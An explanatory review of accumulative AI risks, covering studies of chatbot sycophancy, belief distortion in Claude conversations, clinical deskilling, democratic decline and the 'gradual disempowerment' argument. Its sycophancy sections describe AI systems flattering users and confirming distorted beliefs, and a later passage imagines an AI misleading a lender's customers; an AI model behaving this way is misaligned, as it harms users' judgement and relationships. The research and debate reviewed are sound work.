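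Nagaraj and Lee extend the result to agents that run continuously. If nothing can intercept the irreversible event, the chance that it eventually happens depends only on how often such events arise, whatever the policy for monitoring and intervention. They therefore recommend limiting shared dependence on any single model before problems occur. Their numbers are illustrative, and they leave open how to estimate the real rates. This gap is serious because the rates that matter most are far too low for tests like METR's to measure.

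An agent that cannot delete files, make payments or publish anything is safer but much less useful. Where a company cannot remove a dangerous permission, it can limit how often agents use it. The company in the example could keep the yearly chance of losing the backup below 1 per cent by allowing the agent about 100,000 actions a year with that permission, which is two days' work.

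## Everyday AI use and gradual changes in belief and skill

A chatbot that only answers questions can still change what people believe and which skills they keep practising. A slow decline in a person's judgement is much harder to detect than an AI agent's damage to a document, because there is no original to compare it with.

*Epistemic degradation* is a decline in the ability of individuals or a whole society to form accurate beliefs and notice mistakes. Researchers could look for it by examining how accurate people's beliefs are, how independently they judge, how much views vary across a population, and what people can do without help.

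Individual accuracy can rise while group accuracy falls. Suppose 11 doctors each diagnose a condition correctly 80 per cent of the time and make independent mistakes. The majority is right about 99 per cent of the time. If all 11 instead follow the same AI system, which is right 95 per cent of the time, every doctor becomes more accurate but the panel becomes less accurate, and nobody on it objects when the system is wrong.

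People can lose a skill without losing their judgement. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of someone who starts using GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars. The loss matters if people need the skill to check the tool or to manage when it fails. A separate problem is that a society could keep its judgement but lose the power to act on it.

### Acceptable answers in a harmful sequence

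Safety tests often judge a chatbot's answers one at a time. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue that a series of acceptable answers can still do harm. They imagine someone who keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule. But over many sessions the chatbot may keep endorsing the same account, until the user finds it hard to consider any other.

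Suppose a woman thinks it 50 per cent likely that a colleague has betrayed her, and each agreeable reply from an AI raises the odds by 3 per cent. One reply moves her belief from 50 to 50.7 per cent, which no test would detect. After 100 replies it is 95 per cent, although she has learned nothing new about the colleague. If a friend also disagrees after every tenth reply, lowering the odds by a quarter each time, she ends at about 52 per cent, so the outcome depends heavily on whether she still talks to the friend.

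Li and colleagues give three reasons why such harm is hard to see. First, it has no striking moment. A reviewer can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a gradual loss of confidence in one's own judgement leaves no such record. Second, its cause is hard to establish, because a person who becomes isolated while using a chatbot may have turned to it out of loneliness. Third, it is hard to measure, because researchers have to choose an outcome, a period and a baseline, and an average can hide a group that is doing badly.

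Someone who argues that a harm is hard to see could dismiss any evidence against it. Li and colleagues partly guard against this by requiring researchers to specify what would count as an adverse outcome. They also accept that repeated AI use can help people learn or feel less lonely.

Li and colleagues draw on research into social media, including a study in which people who received approval for expressing moral outrage online later expressed more of it. They think chatbots could create a tighter feedback loop than social media does, because a chatbot writes each reply for one person instead of selecting from existing posts. It may also remember earlier conversations and advise the same person on work, shopping and relationships. They call this a hypothesis. The comparison suggests what to investigate, but it doesn't prove that chatbots cause the same harm.

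### One week of conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, used its model Claude to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, which a conversation has if it could lead users to form false beliefs, or if users let Claude make moral judgements or personal decisions that ought to reflect their own values. A conversation in which Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot would count as severe.

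The most common severe type, the potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software.

Claude seldom invented the false belief and more often agreed emphatically with something the user already suspected, and the user built on the agreement. Users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and of having acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say that it "wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because most people who regret a message don't come back to say so.

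The rates for severe cases are only approximate. On a test set, Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale had only four levels, and a rating of severe counted as agreement where a person would have said moderate. The researchers also could not follow a user from one conversation to the next, so the study provides little evidence about the long sequences that worry Li and colleagues.

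Evidence that the problem is growing comes from a different sample, of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. A shift towards personal subjects doesn't fully explain the rise, because the rate also rose within the riskiest subjects.

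The mix of people who leave ratings may also have changed. Suppose that 60 of every 100 rated conversations are complaints about simple errors, and 4 of the other 40 are worrying. If a better model reduces the complaints to 20 and nothing else changes, 4 of the remaining 60 conversations are worrying, and the rate rises from 4 to 6.7 per cent. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause of the rise they observed, so worrying conversations may not have become more common in ordinary use.

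Users rated these conversations more favorably than average. This is a concern because developers train models on human ratings, and a model trained only to please users would learn to agree with them. However, when the researchers tested the kind of model that scores answers during training, it did not strongly encourage or discourage disempowering replies.

### What 0.07 per cent of a billion users means

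OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 per cent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, notes that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first figure comes to about 560,000 people.

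That is many people who may need help, but the figure doesn't show that chatbots made them ill. Some people in any large population have psychosis or mania, and OpenAI gave no comparable figure for people who don't use ChatGPT. If the rate among non-users were the same, the 700,000 would reflect only the size of the user base.

The count may also include many healthy people. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 300,000 of a billion users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the detector finds 90 per cent of them, or 270,000. If it also wrongly flags 0.043 per cent of everyone else, that adds about 430,000 people, so more than half of the roughly 700,000 people flagged are healthy.

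A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. If the same 700,000 people were counted every week, the yearly total would be 700,000, which would suggest a small group in lasting trouble. If different people were counted each week, the total would be about 36 million, which would suggest that many people had a brief episode.

Neither total would show that a society's judgement is failing. In a town of 10,000 users, 7 would show these signs in a given week, and the other 9,993 could still argue, vote and notice when something was wrong. A slight loss of judgement in all 10,000 might do more damage but would not appear in a count of emergencies. Researchers studying leaded petrol eventually had blood tests and IQ scores for ordinary children, whereas most of the large-scale figures on chatbots cover only extreme cases.

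*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *standing condition* for a continuing low-level harm across a large population, with no clear start or end and no single incident. Incident-reporting rules tend to miss such harms.

Correction can be quick once a developer identifies a problem. OpenAI estimated that one update to its model cut the rate of undesired replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65 per cent. The new model reached its users far faster than unleaded petrol could replace leaded. But OpenAI measured the improvement against its own standards, and the clinicians who helped judge replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. An update also doesn't correct beliefs that people have already formed. Most users in Sharma's sample who had adopted a distorted belief showed no regret.

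### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

Experiments can separate the effect of a chatbot from the reasons people use it. Several have tested sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users whether or not they are right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship than those who used a non-sycophantic one. When people only read a hypothetical chat, the difference was 28 per cent. In both experiments, people trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more likely to want to use it again.

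Those results come from single encounters. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. They randomly assigned some to discuss personal matters every other day with a chatbot that either agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. The rest used no chatbot for the study.

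People with the agreeable chatbot ended up almost as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. Their preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than the neutral group's. They also rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. A difference of that size means the average person in the agreeable group is less satisfied than about 58 per cent of the neutral group.

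However, they spent no less time with other people, showed no loss of intellectual humility, and were no more certain of their views than the neutral group. The shift in where people wanted to seek advice appeared early and then persisted, whereas a harm that builds up should keep growing. Only the feeling of being understood by the chatbot increased steadily. But the study lasted only three weeks, and it could not test the effect of memory because the chatbot did not retain earlier conversations. The comparison with a neutral chatbot also doesn't show that using a chatbot is worse than using none.

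In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the agreeable one. Developers who let users choose the style may therefore provide a lot of agreement.

In another trial, described by Li and colleagues, Fang and colleagues assigned people to different kinds of chatbot conversation for four weeks. The kind of conversation made no significant difference to the outcomes measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling.

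Evidence on the variety of ideas is less reassuring. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) reanalysed brainstorming experiments and found that the ideas people produced with ChatGPT were more alike than those produced without it. A person working alone would not notice this, because they would have no one else's ideas to compare with their own.

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues reach a related result in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, using a mathematical model of people who learn partly from AI summaries of one another's beliefs. In the model, replacing several specialised systems with a single general one makes people learn less well about at least one subject. The proof doesn't establish how large the loss would be in practice.

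### Doctors after the AI is switched off

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland that introduced an AI system for detecting growths in late 2021. Zhou (2025) explains in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. These doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards.

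The fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. It may also have causes other than AI use, because the study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who notes that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, nearly doubled to 1,382 after the system arrived, so tired doctors may have missed more. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead.

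A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations in the first phase and 27.2 per cent in the last. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, there was no real change between the less experienced group's first and last phases.

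Small numbers limit this trial too. For the experienced doctors, the uncertainty range includes a fall to about 23 per cent, not far from the Polish result. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. Together, the two studies leave it uncertain how large the effect is, or even whether it exists.

Even if the Polish figure is right, patients may gain overall. A review of 44 randomised trials, which Zhou cites, found that AI raised detection from 36.7 to 44.7 per cent. The same 8-point gain would take a doctor who started at 28.4 per cent to 36.4 per cent with AI, while the Polish figure implies a fall to 22.4 per cent without it. Overall detection would rise if the doctor used AI in more than about 43 per cent of examinations. The loss of skill would matter when the system failed or when a doctor moved to a hospital that didn't have it.

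A tool's design can also affect how much its users learn. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, cite an experiment in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17 per cent lower than other students in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers eliminated the loss.

### When AI makes people better informed

Conversations with AI can also correct false beliefs. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand published an experiment with 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. A short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to argue against the theory using evidence, reduced belief in it by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. This is strong evidence against the idea that talking to AI generally makes people more credulous. It also shows that a short conversation can change a firmly held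 belief, so a model's effect on beliefs depends greatly on what its developer instructs or trains it to do.

In medicine, the evidence that AI improves accuracy is stronger than the evidence that it erodes skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews both. The largest trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to breast screening with or without AI support. Doctors found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and their workload was 44 per cent lower with AI. The number of cancers that appeared between screenings did not increase.

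An accurate model doesn't always make its user more accurate. In a trial of written medical cases, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92 per cent. The doctors with access can hardly have followed it blindly, since they would have scored higher if they had.

AI systems have also become about as good as the best people at forecasting world events. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems statistically tied on questions from May to August. A person who defers to such a forecast is probably better informed, even if less independent.

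Fears about earlier technology also offer a reason for caution. A 2024 review of research on online misinformation by Budak, Nyhan and colleagues in *Nature* found that most people see little false or inflammatory content, and that exposure is concentrated in a small group who actively look for it. The most worrying conversations with AI could also be concentrated in a small group who seek them out, although a chatbot can produce a false claim for a user who wasn't looking for one.

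Averages may hide effects in both directions. Li and colleagues cite a study of adolescents in which social media use was associated with better moods for some, worse moods for others and little change for the rest. If a chatbot improved the judgement of 60 per cent of its users by 1 point on some scale and worsened that of the other 40 per cent by 1.5 points, the average change would be zero, and a trial could correctly show no average effect despite the harm to the second group. A collection of alarming cases from that group would provide no information about the users who benefited.

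### Has anyone found a point of no return?

Almost any single answer from a chatbot would pass the survivability criterion. Developers restrict what one answer may contain, but nobody limits the combined effect of billions of answers, and it is unclear what unit such a limit would be set in. The point of no return would come when too few people could tell that an AI system was wrong, or teach others to do so. People can relearn a forgotten skill from someone who still has it, but if nobody did, they would have to rediscover it.

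Park and colleagues built a model of how that might happen. H is human skill on a scale from 0 to 1, and D is the share of tasks people hand to AI. Skill changes at the rate

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD,

where α is the speed of learning, β is the speed of forgetting, and ε is a small allowance for learning from nothing. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. With ε at 0.01 and the AI switched off, people whose skill is at 0.5 improve about 25 times as fast as people who start from zero.

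In the simulations, skill stays above 0.8 while AI is less than 80 per cent as capable as human experts. Skill falls most steeply when AI reaches about 85 per cent, and is down to 0.16 at 90 per cent. Requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raises skill at the 90 per cent level to 0.31, which is still a severe loss.

By the researchers' own scoring, GPT-4 passed the 85 per cent mark in March 2023. They say that the threshold follows from their equations and that nobody has observed one. They used single before-and-after comparisons, including the disputed Polish result, to estimate how fast people forget. They warn that recovery could take centuries, but this depends mostly on the value of α. In their equation, once people stop using AI altogether, a population that starts from zero takes only a little over twice as long to reach 0.5 as one that starts from 0.1.

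*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the knowledge a society shares. A doctor who works through a difficult case helps the patient and also adds a little to medical knowledge. If AI supplies the answer, the patient still benefits, but the doctor may add nothing to that knowledge.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reduce the model to a version of the stock formula in which the stock is something people want to keep. Some shared knowledge goes out of date each year, and human effort replaces it. If 5 per cent is lost each year and effort adds 5 units, the stock holds steady at 100. If effort halves, the stock declines towards 50, reaching 75 after about 14 years. If people gain less from their own effort as shared knowledge shrinks, and so put in even less, there is a tipping point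 past which the decline sustains itself.

The collapse happens only if people sharply reduce their effort as AI improves, and Kallel and El Louadi point out that Acemoglu and colleagues did not estimate how much people reduce it. The most relevant evidence comes from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions in public. New questions fell by about a quarter, relative to similar sites, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Programmers may be sharing less knowledge, or they may have moved the same discussions to private chats and company websites. They may also have spent the time they saved on harder problems and so added to shared knowledge.

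A society could still recover in this model, but according to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, governments would first have to suspend the use of AI agents until shared knowledge had grown back past the tipping point, then permanently cap the accuracy of AI advice. Kallel and El Louadi consider that politically unrealistic. Better ways of pooling what people know would help whether or not a tipping point exists.

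Nobody has measured a point of no return, and no study has yet shown a society approaching one. Regular tests of unaided skill would at least show the direction of change. Šucha (2026), in *AI's Real Danger Is What It Does Well*, argues that institutions usually measure their output, which AI keeps high even as the staff's own judgement declines. He proposes tracking the gap between what staff can do with AI and without it. The unaided score is more important than the gap, because the gap also widens when the AI improves. If staff keep scoring 70 alone while a better model raises their assisted score from 80 to 95, the gap grows from 10 to 25 although nobody has lost any skill.

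These tests will be most useful if they start while many people still work without AI. Scientists can measure lead levels from before industry in Greenland ice, but researchers in 2040 will have no similar record of how well doctors or programmers worked without AI in 2026 unless someone tests them now.

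## Gradual loss of human influence over institutions

People who can tell that something is wrong also need the power to change it. They can vote, sue, publish or protest, but these actions work only if officials, judges and editors are free to respond. Governments in many countries have reduced that freedom in small steps, mostly without AI, and political scientists have studied how often countries recover.

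### Democratic decline by lawful steps

An elected leader can weaken a democracy without a coup. In January 2016 Poland's new government passed a law that let the treasury minister hire and fire the heads of public radio and television. Over the following months, dozens of journalists, editors and managers lost their jobs. In 2020 India tightened its limits on foreign funding for campaign groups and charities. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr report in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (2025) that 130 countries restricted such groups by law or policy between 1990 and 2024. A country can survive any one of these measures and repeal it later, so each would pass the survivability criterion.

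Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg, turns the judgements of more than 4,200 experts into democracy scores between 0 and 1. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) used these scores to identify 44 countries that were becoming less democratic in 2025, up from 12 in 2005. These countries contain 41 per cent of the world's people. Twenty-eight of them were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those no longer are.

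In the 44 countries where democracy was declining, governments interfered most often with the people who report problems. Media censorship worsened in 32 of these countries and repression of civil society groups worsened in 30, while elections became less free and fair in 20. When a government silences reporters first, its later steps are also harder to see.

The researchers record a decline only when yearly losses of more than 0.01 add up to more than 0.1, because a smaller change could be an error in the ratings. A country that lost 0.011 a year would take ten years to be counted. Cambodia, which was already far from democratic, joined the list only in the 2026 report, after a decade of marginal losses that began in 2015.

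The size of the worldwide decline depends on how researchers average the scores. The average country's score has fallen 10 per cent from its 2012 peak, back to its 1995 level. When countries are weighted by population, the average has fallen 30 per cent from its 2003 peak, back to its 1978 level, largely because scores have dropped in India and other populous countries. Both figures rest on expert judgement, which is easier to dispute than a physical measurement such as a blood test for lead.

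### How often countries recover

A V-Dem policy brief from January 2025 lists 99 declines that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023. In roughly 80 per cent of them, the country stopped being a democracy. Since 1994 the share has been slightly higher, at 41 of the 49 cases with a known outcome. However, democracy returned after 54 per cent of the breakdowns since 1994.

Successful reversals of democratic decline usually came within four to six years of its start, or about one electoral cycle. As of January 2025, with the possible exception of Bolivia, no broken democracy had returned to its earlier level after a decline lasting more than ten years. The delay itself may not prevent recovery, because countries with long declines may have had weak institutions to begin with. But if it does, a method that can take ten years to confirm a slow decline may confirm it too late.

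Recovery also tends to be brief. Bianchi and colleagues found that nearly 90 per cent of the countries that have returned to democracy since 1994 failed to sustain their regained level for five years. If both figures applied to the same 100 broken democracies, 54 would recover and about six would hold their gains for five years. This is a rough estimate because the two studies count cases differently. Some of the later declines may also have been small.

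Bianchi and colleagues attribute part of this pattern to the laws and appointees that the previous government leaves behind. Both stay in place, much as CFCs stay in the air after the factories close. Poland's governing party lost power in 2023, but the judges it had placed on the Constitutional Tribunal obstructed the next government's media reforms. A new government can remove such appointees slowly by following the rules or quickly by breaking them, but breaking them weakens the rule of law it wants to restore. It may also keep the extra powers it has inherited.

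The United States shows how quickly a judgment of recovery can look premature. In January 2025, V-Dem listed it with Brazil and Poland among democracies that had stopped a decline before breaking down. Fourteen months later, Nord and colleagues judged that it was in a new decline and ranked its democratic loss since 2023 as the fourth largest among countries whose decline did not follow a recent democratic gain. They still classify it as a democracy and found its elections largely unaffected.

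### Why institutions are a special case

People use courts, elections and the press to correct other harms. In the case of leaded petrol, for example, Senate hearings gave Clair Patterson a public platform, and an appeal court later upheld the phase-out. If such institutions weaken, people take longer to recognise and correct every kind of harm, including those unrelated to politics.

Suppose a pollutant builds up by one unit a year and reaches the point of no return at 100 units. People notice it at 60 and need 30 years to stop it, so it peaks at 90. Now suppose parliament passes 30 unrelated laws over the years, each adding six months to the time a correction takes. One law restricts who may sue, for example, and another cuts an inspector's budget. The correction now takes 45 years, and the pollutant reaches 105 units. Reviewers would not have found a threat to survival in any one of those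 laws, or looked at the laws when they reviewed the pollutant.

Viking 1 lost its margin for error in the same way when its first receiver failed. Anyone assessing a single decision therefore has to consider how much capacity for correction is left, as well as how much the decision would remove. When someone proposes a change to courts, elections or the press, a legislature could do this by reviewing all such changes since a fixed date. The fixed date would stop officials from treating each loss as the new normal, which they can do when wetlands are lost.

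### Decisive and accumulative AI risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could end civilisation or permanently cripple it. A *decisive* risk comes from an abrupt, large event, such as a superintelligent system pursuing a goal that destroys humanity. An *accumulative* risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

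Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a story set in 2040. Fake videos and targeted propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible, surveillance has made people afraid to speak, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. Order is harder to restore because people no longer trust what they hear, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

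A blackout across three continents would be a disaster in any year, so the two kinds of risk are harder to separate in the story than in the definitions. A useful test is whether society would have recovered from the same attack with the trust and jobs it had in 2025. If so, the accumulated damage prevented recovery, and society would still have been vulnerable to the next attack even if this one had been stopped.

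Critics could object that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and cites COVID-19 as a local crisis that quickly disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads fast, but weaker evidence for permanent collapse, because the world's economies recovered.

Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh proposes that separate bodies monitor their own sectors and share what they find, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI. That seems feasible, but somebody would still have to decide how much combined damage is too much, and Kasirzadeh leaves that question for later work.

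### Banks that looked safe until they failed

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh compares accumulative AI risk to a financial crisis. Banks gradually reduced their cash reserves during decades of deregulation. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so isolated failures caused little alarm and did not lead to stricter rules. The system seemed robust until reserves were so low that a single shock could bring it down.

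Suppose ten banks each hold 10 units of cash, and one suddenly has to pay out 12. It borrows 2 from the others and survives. Years later each bank holds only 3. A bank that has to pay out 12 must now borrow 9, but the other nine hold 27 between them, so it still survives and the system appears as safe as before. Then a shock takes 4 from every bank at once. All ten are short and none can lend, whereas with the original 10 units each would have had 6 left.

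Vredenburgh argues that an accident might warn people of a decisive risk, but that a system losing its resilience may produce no serious accident until it is close to failing. This is a problem for anyone who expects an accident to prompt stricter rules on AI. Central banks now use stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock, to find this kind of weakness earlier.

Vredenburgh also explains why the precautionary principle may not help. Roughly, it forbids choices that carry a sufficient chance of very serious harm. If a government applies it to one AI system at a time, the risk from each is tiny and the benefit may be large, so the principle may even favour going ahead. If the government applies it to all such systems together, the principle may call for a halt. Neither the principle nor the survivability criterion determines whether to assess the systems individually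 or together.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose nearly all influence over the economy, culture and government without a collapse, and even while becoming richer. AI systems would not have to seek power or disobey their instructions for this to happen. Companies, officials and consumers would each hand over a little more work because AI did it better or more cheaply.

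In the milder form of this loss, *relative disempowerment*, people keep their wealth but lose their share of influence. In the worse form, *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment passes the first half of the survivability criterion because everyone is alive and comfortable, but it fails the second half if people can no longer change course.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that institutions serve people partly because institutions need people. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of American spending, and workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. Governments rely on citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. The paper points to *rentier states*, which get their income from oil or similar sources and can more easily ignore their citizens than states that depend on taxes.

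The evidence that governments serve people because they depend on them is mixed. Kuwait, an oil state, suspended its elected parliament indefinitely in 2024. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still has one of the three highest scores in the V-Dem democracy data, so a government can keep serving people after it gains another source of income. Norway still needs people as workers, police and soldiers, though, and AI might eventually replace them too. Dependence on people is also far from sufficient for good government. Nearly three quarters of the world's population live in autocracies, almost all of which depend on human labour.

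Kulveit and colleagues then argue that AI will reduce this need. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complex ones, whereas AI could eventually do almost all mental work. This is the least certain part of the argument. Workers' share of income stayed stable through a century of automation, which is a good reason to doubt that it will soon collapse, but a weaker one if machines can also do whatever new jobs appear. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, developers still submitted the code even when AI was writing most of it.

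Competition puts anyone who holds back from replacing people with AI at a disadvantage. Suppose ten delivery firms each earn a profit of 3 per cent of their costs, and having people review AI systems' decisions adds 5 per cent to those costs. A firm that keeps its reviewers while the other nine dismiss theirs will lose money. A law requiring reviewers at all ten would remove the disadvantage, because they could all raise their prices. But firms abroad might not follow it, and Kulveit and colleagues expect countries to face the same pressure in defence and trade.

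Competition can also slow the handover, because a firm loses money when its AI pays the wrong refunds. But competition only discourages mistakes that hurt the firm. A lender might profit from an AI system that misleads its customers, for example, and competition would then reward the lender for removing the employee who used to object.

Finally, losses in one area cause losses in others. If AI takes most jobs, people may ask the state to support them with taxes on AI companies. The state then needs its citizens' work less, even as they become more dependent on its payments. Companies can also spend their growing profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

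Whether this leads to collapse depends on how strong the links are. Suppose that each point of influence people lose over the economy causes them to lose half a point over politics, and vice versa. An initial loss of one point in the economy then levels off at about 1.3 points. If each link passes on 0.9 of a point, the loss levels off at about 5.3. It continues without limit only if each link passes on the full point or more. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think the links exist but don't estimate their strength, so their argument shows that a spiral is possible but not how likely it is.

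### Would people notice and stop it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for describing forces that make the problem worse and omitting those that would counter it. He argues that they portray the public as passive and AI as spreading at much the same speed everywhere. He expects organised resistance instead. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on AI. Skilled professionals who fear for their jobs may be better at organising than the textile workers were.

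The criticism is partly fair, because resistance would weaken the links in the example above and might keep the losses from growing without limit. But Kasirzadeh's model allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss why people might notice and still fail to act. Resistance may also come too late or achieve little. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. He also expects people whose living depends on AI to defend it, so resistance could lead to a bitter conflict instead of correcting the problem.

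The record of democratic decline gives some support to both sides. In more than half of the breakdowns since 1994, people noticed and democracy returned. They restored it through elections, independent courts, broad opposition coalitions and mass protests, according to V-Dem. All of these depend on other people's cooperation. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, lawmakers voted it down within hours, and many of the soldiers sent to parliament were reluctant to use force.

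Kulveit and colleagues fear the loss of this safeguard. Automated police and armies would have no such reluctance unless somebody built it in, and automated surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it began. AI might therefore do less to start a democratic decline than to prevent recovery from it. Governments could protect the safeguard by keeping people in certain posts, even where machines would be cheaper. This would cost much less than keeping people in every job.

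One objection is that people will still own the companies and the machines, and so can tell them what to do. Kulveit and colleagues answer with an example from the researcher Beren Millidge. England's landowners had most of the country's wealth and legal power when the industrial revolution began, but still lost influence to factory owners. Property therefore doesn't guarantee influence when the economy changes quickly. But the landowners lost out to other people, who could be taxed and voted against, so the example is weaker evidence about whether humanity as a whole would lose control to machines.

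Legal control may also give people little influence in practice. A minister may have the right to overrule an AI system that drafts regulations, but lack the time or staff to understand them. If the minister consults a second AI system, the decision still depends on AI.

### Slow adoption and resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that useful inventions spread only as fast as people and organisations can adapt. Factory owners, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electricity because they first had to redesign their factories. On this view, institutions will have time to learn from mistakes, and much human work will consist of directing and supervising AI.

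Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan updated the position in November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but they still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of its effects. They call for institutional reform and describe societal resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

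Gradual disempowerment doesn't require fast adoption, so slower adoption answers only part of the argument. It would give voters and officials more time to respond, but that helps only if they use it. With leaded petrol, officials had half a century and didn't look for harm during much of that time. Narayanan and Kapoor do address slow political damage, arguing in their 2025 essay that if AI is a normal technology, harms such as democratic decline and the loss of a free press matter more than the catastrophes that dominate debate.

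The two camps therefore agree on much of what to do, including strengthening democratic institutions. They disagree mainly about whether institutions can stay strong while competitors hand over more of their decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and limiting what AI systems may own. They expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, because each one reduces profit and so creates a reason to evade it. This incentive is a real weakness, but societies have kept many costly rules for a long time, including bans on child labour and limits on working hours.

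The time available also differs between countries. Jedlička expects the European Union's stronger employment protections to soften the effects there, and the Chinese government to control AI more tightly. These differences make a uniform worldwide loss of influence less likely and let governments learn from one another's mistakes. They would help less if the countries that adopted AI fastest became powerful enough to set terms for the rest.

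### Observed losses and possible measures

By late 2026, researchers had observed parts of this process but not the whole. Democratic decline through small steps is well documented, though Nord and colleagues attribute the current cases to the actions of leaders, parties and armies, not to AI. There is also evidence that people check less of what AI does, such as the decline in human code review. Nobody has yet shown that a government became less responsive because AI had replaced its taxpayers or officials, and the claim that such a loss would be permanent is a forecast.

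Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that could show whether the forecast is coming true. For the economy, they would track AI's share of national income, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest tracking how much widely read or watched material is made mainly by people. For politics, they would track the complexity of new laws, the use of AI in courts and policing, and whether votes still change what governments do.

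These measures could easily mislead. AI's share of a company's decisions would rise whether managers used it to carry out their own plans or approved whatever it suggested. Kulveit and colleagues list the difference between helping people and displacing them as an open research problem. One way to tell the two apart is to plant errors in a sample of AI recommendations and count how many the managers reject. If they caught 90 of 100 errors one year and 40 a few years later, they would have lost much of their control, even if their formal powers had not changed.

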